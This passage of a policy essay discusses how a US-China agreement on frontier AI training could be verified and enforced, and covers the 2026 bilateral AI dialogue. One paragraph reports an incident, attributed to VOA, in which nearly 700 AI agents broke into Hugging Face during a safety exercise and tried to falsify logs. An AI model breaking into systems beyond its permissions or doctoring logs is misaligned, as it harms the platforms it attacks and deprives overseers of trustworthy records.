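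A state that leads in AI might also accept limits in return for other benefits. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons help their members with peaceful uses of the technology, which gives states a reason to join. But that help mainly attracts countries that lack the technology. It is less obvious what China could offer the United States to give up part of its lead.

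### From an odd reading to a finding

Most of what a verifier notices at first will be ambiguous. If its only options are to ignore an odd reading or accuse a nuclear power of cheating, it will usually ignore the reading. The parties can avoid this by agreeing in advance on a series of small, escalating steps. The deadlines here are illustrative and fit the two weeks assumed above.

| Step | What happens | Deadline |
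|---|---|---|
| Question | The secretariat asks for an explanation through a permanent channel | Day 3 |
| Records | The state opens the data behind chosen hashes in a trusted cluster | Day 7 |
| Visit | Inspectors get managed access to the site | Day 14 |
| Finding | The secretariat reports that it has an explanation, no explanation, or proof of a breach | Day 21 |
| Response | Closer inspection, then loss of market access or other benefits | After the finding |

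The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 that helped them avoid miscalculations during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973, according to War on the Rocks. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a similar arrangement for AI, in which groups of technical officials, companies and cybersecurity experts would consult each other and review each incident afterwards.

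The secretariat should be able to report that it has no explanation without accusing any state of cheating. Closer inspection is then a sensible response, because it causes an honest state some inconvenience but makes it harder for a cheating state to hide violations. For more serious cases, Daley also suggests suspending access to the other side's market.

To tell a fault from cheating, the verifier can compare how likely the evidence is if the state is cheating with how likely it is if the state is honest. Suppose the verifier starts with a 1% suspicion that a data centre hides a forbidden run. A day's records are missing, which happens in a given month at 5% of honest sites and 50% of cheating ones. That raises the suspicion to about 9%. A power meter then shows full load on the missing day, although the state says the chips were idle. If this is twenty times as likely at a cheating site,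 the suspicion rises to 67%. The state then recovers a backup, and the trusted cluster reproduces a permitted job that used the power. If an honest state is fifty times as likely as a cheating one to be able to show this, the suspicion falls to 4%. Each step multiplies the odds of cheating by the ratio of the two likelihoods, which works only if the pieces of evidence are independent. A single power cut, for example, could both destroy records and make a meter misread.

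If a state could report a record lost after the verifier asked for it, it could claim to have lost any record it wanted to hide. To prevent this, the agreement can require operators to report faults within an hour, before the verifier picks its sample. If the sample covers 2% of the records and includes three of ten missing records, the probability of that happening by chance is less than one in a thousand.

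A verifier can find out what happened without learning who was responsible. A government may claim, sometimes truthfully, that a company acted alone. Daley mentions runs split between companies or countries, which the verifier has to add up before it can blame anyone. An AI agent could also start work on a cluster without an order from any official. In the incident that VOA describes, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to falsify the logs.

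An agreement can avoid having to establish intent by making the state responsible for how it responds to a prohibited run. Whoever started the run, the state would have to stop it, hand over the records and freeze the model within a set time. A government that did this would face no more than extra inspections, while refusing would be a breach even if the run had been an accident.

### Who checks and who punishes

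A verifier establishes facts, and governments decide what to do about them. This separation protects the verifier, because if its reports automatically triggered sanctions, states would pressure its staff not to find violations. But findings that never have consequences will not deter anyone. The International Atomic Energy Agency can report a state to the UN Security Council, but the United States and China could each veto any attempt by the Council to punish them.

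A bilateral agreement depends on what each party can withhold from the other. If China trained AI models in secret, the United States could stop declaring its own training runs, suspend chip sales or cancel trade concessions. Ending its own compliance would be the simplest response, but it would also end the warning of Chinese training runs that the United States wanted from the agreement, so the smaller penalties would need to come first.

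The parties could inspect each other, as under START. Each would trust its own inspectors, and the parties could start without anyone else's approval. Each would also keep using its own satellites and spies. However, American inspectors in a Chinese data centre would work for the government most interested in stealing from it. If two states disagreed about a finding, they would also have no third party to settle the dispute.

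An international body could employ inspectors from countries with less to gain. It could also cover data centres in third countries, keep the same staff for decades and assure smaller states that the two leading states were complying. But more people would learn each secret, more governments would have to agree on every rule, and a state might suspect inspectors of reporting to their home countries.

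Whether states need a joint secretariat or an international body depends on their aim. *Arms control for artificial intelligence* (2023) contrasts the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is meant to keep a technology from spreading, with New START, which allowed two states to keep weapons but limited their number. If the United States and China want to monitor each other's largest training runs, a joint secretariat like Daley's is enough to begin with. If they also want to keep other countries from training models that large, they will need an international body, and those countries will ask why they should submit to inspections by the two states with the most chips.

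### Testing before there is a treaty

From the 1970s, an international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades designing and testing verification methods that later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley takes this as evidence that scientists can test such methods together before governments are ready to negotiate an agreement, but adds that twenty years is too long for AI. Daley wants short cycles of tests involving chipmakers, cloud companies, AI companies and independent scientists. These could start as separate national exercises or unofficial ones.

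In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site in the Joint Verification Experiment. A pilot for AI could be equally narrow. Each state could train a small, harmless model on a few hundred chips while the other monitored the run with a network tap it had built. Each could then hide some extra work in the declared run and see whether the other found it. Such a trial would put few secrets at risk and would give both sides a measured rate of missed violations and false alarms, which they now lack. It would provide weaker evidence about a cluster a thousand times larger.

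Panda and McKeon also want the technical work to begin even if a political opening seems unlikely, and they propose an expert exchange on verification. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, by Shih, Song and colleagues, is the most direct attempt so far to find common ground. The Safe AI Forum published it on November 24, 2026. Its twelve authors come from China and the West and include Lu Chuanying, Jeffrey Ding and Wang Dong. They draw on past cooperation between the two countries and ask how broad aims for AI could become specific, checkable claims. They discuss three approaches that could complement each other: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Inspections, zero-knowledge proofs and network taps, respectively, seem to fit these labels.

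Shih and colleagues also consider how the two countries could develop verification tools that both would trust. They write that the mechanisms differ in maturity and that finding practical ones both countries accept will take more research and testing, as well as talks with public authorities and companies.

Some verification methods would take longer to set up than others. States could begin declarations, a contact channel and interviews within months of signing. Cankaya hopes that workers could install taps in weeks or months once factories can make them, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a prototype of their proofs would take about three years. If two governments waited for a crisis before they started testing, they would have only the simplest tools available.

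### The US-China dialogue

The talks now under way are much less ambitious. China announced a dialogue on AI as a result of the May 2026 summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in Beijing, but Washington at first issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first session took place in September as part of trade talks in the United States. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led the session.

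Later that month, after Xi's visit to Washington, both governments confirmed the dialogue and agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows their statements side by side. They are almost identical, except that the White House writes "SI" where Beijing writes "AI". Both say the dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits.

The two governments' public agenda does not include verification. In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected them to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). War on the Rocks points out that neither the dialogue nor the incident channel includes a means of verification or enforcement. It classes both as confidence-building measures,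 which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks mentions this. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The rule would be very hard to check because an officer who approves a machine's plan after two seconds leaves much the same record as one who has thought about it, and the governments have not said which operations count as major.

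Uppsala University (2026) reports that nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight, and that verified compliance has been declining for thirty years.

The two governments set the next session of the dialogue for November 27, according to the Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (聯合新聞網). Experts who spoke to VOA expected it to cover incident reporting rather than wider rules for AI. Even incident reporting requires some of the groundwork for verification. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one state tells the other, and probably hire technical staff to handle the reports. Daley's agreement would need similar laws, thresholds and staff.

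Disputes unrelated to AI safety could also disrupt the dialogue, because the governments conduct it through their trade talks. Their trade truce expires on January 10, 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
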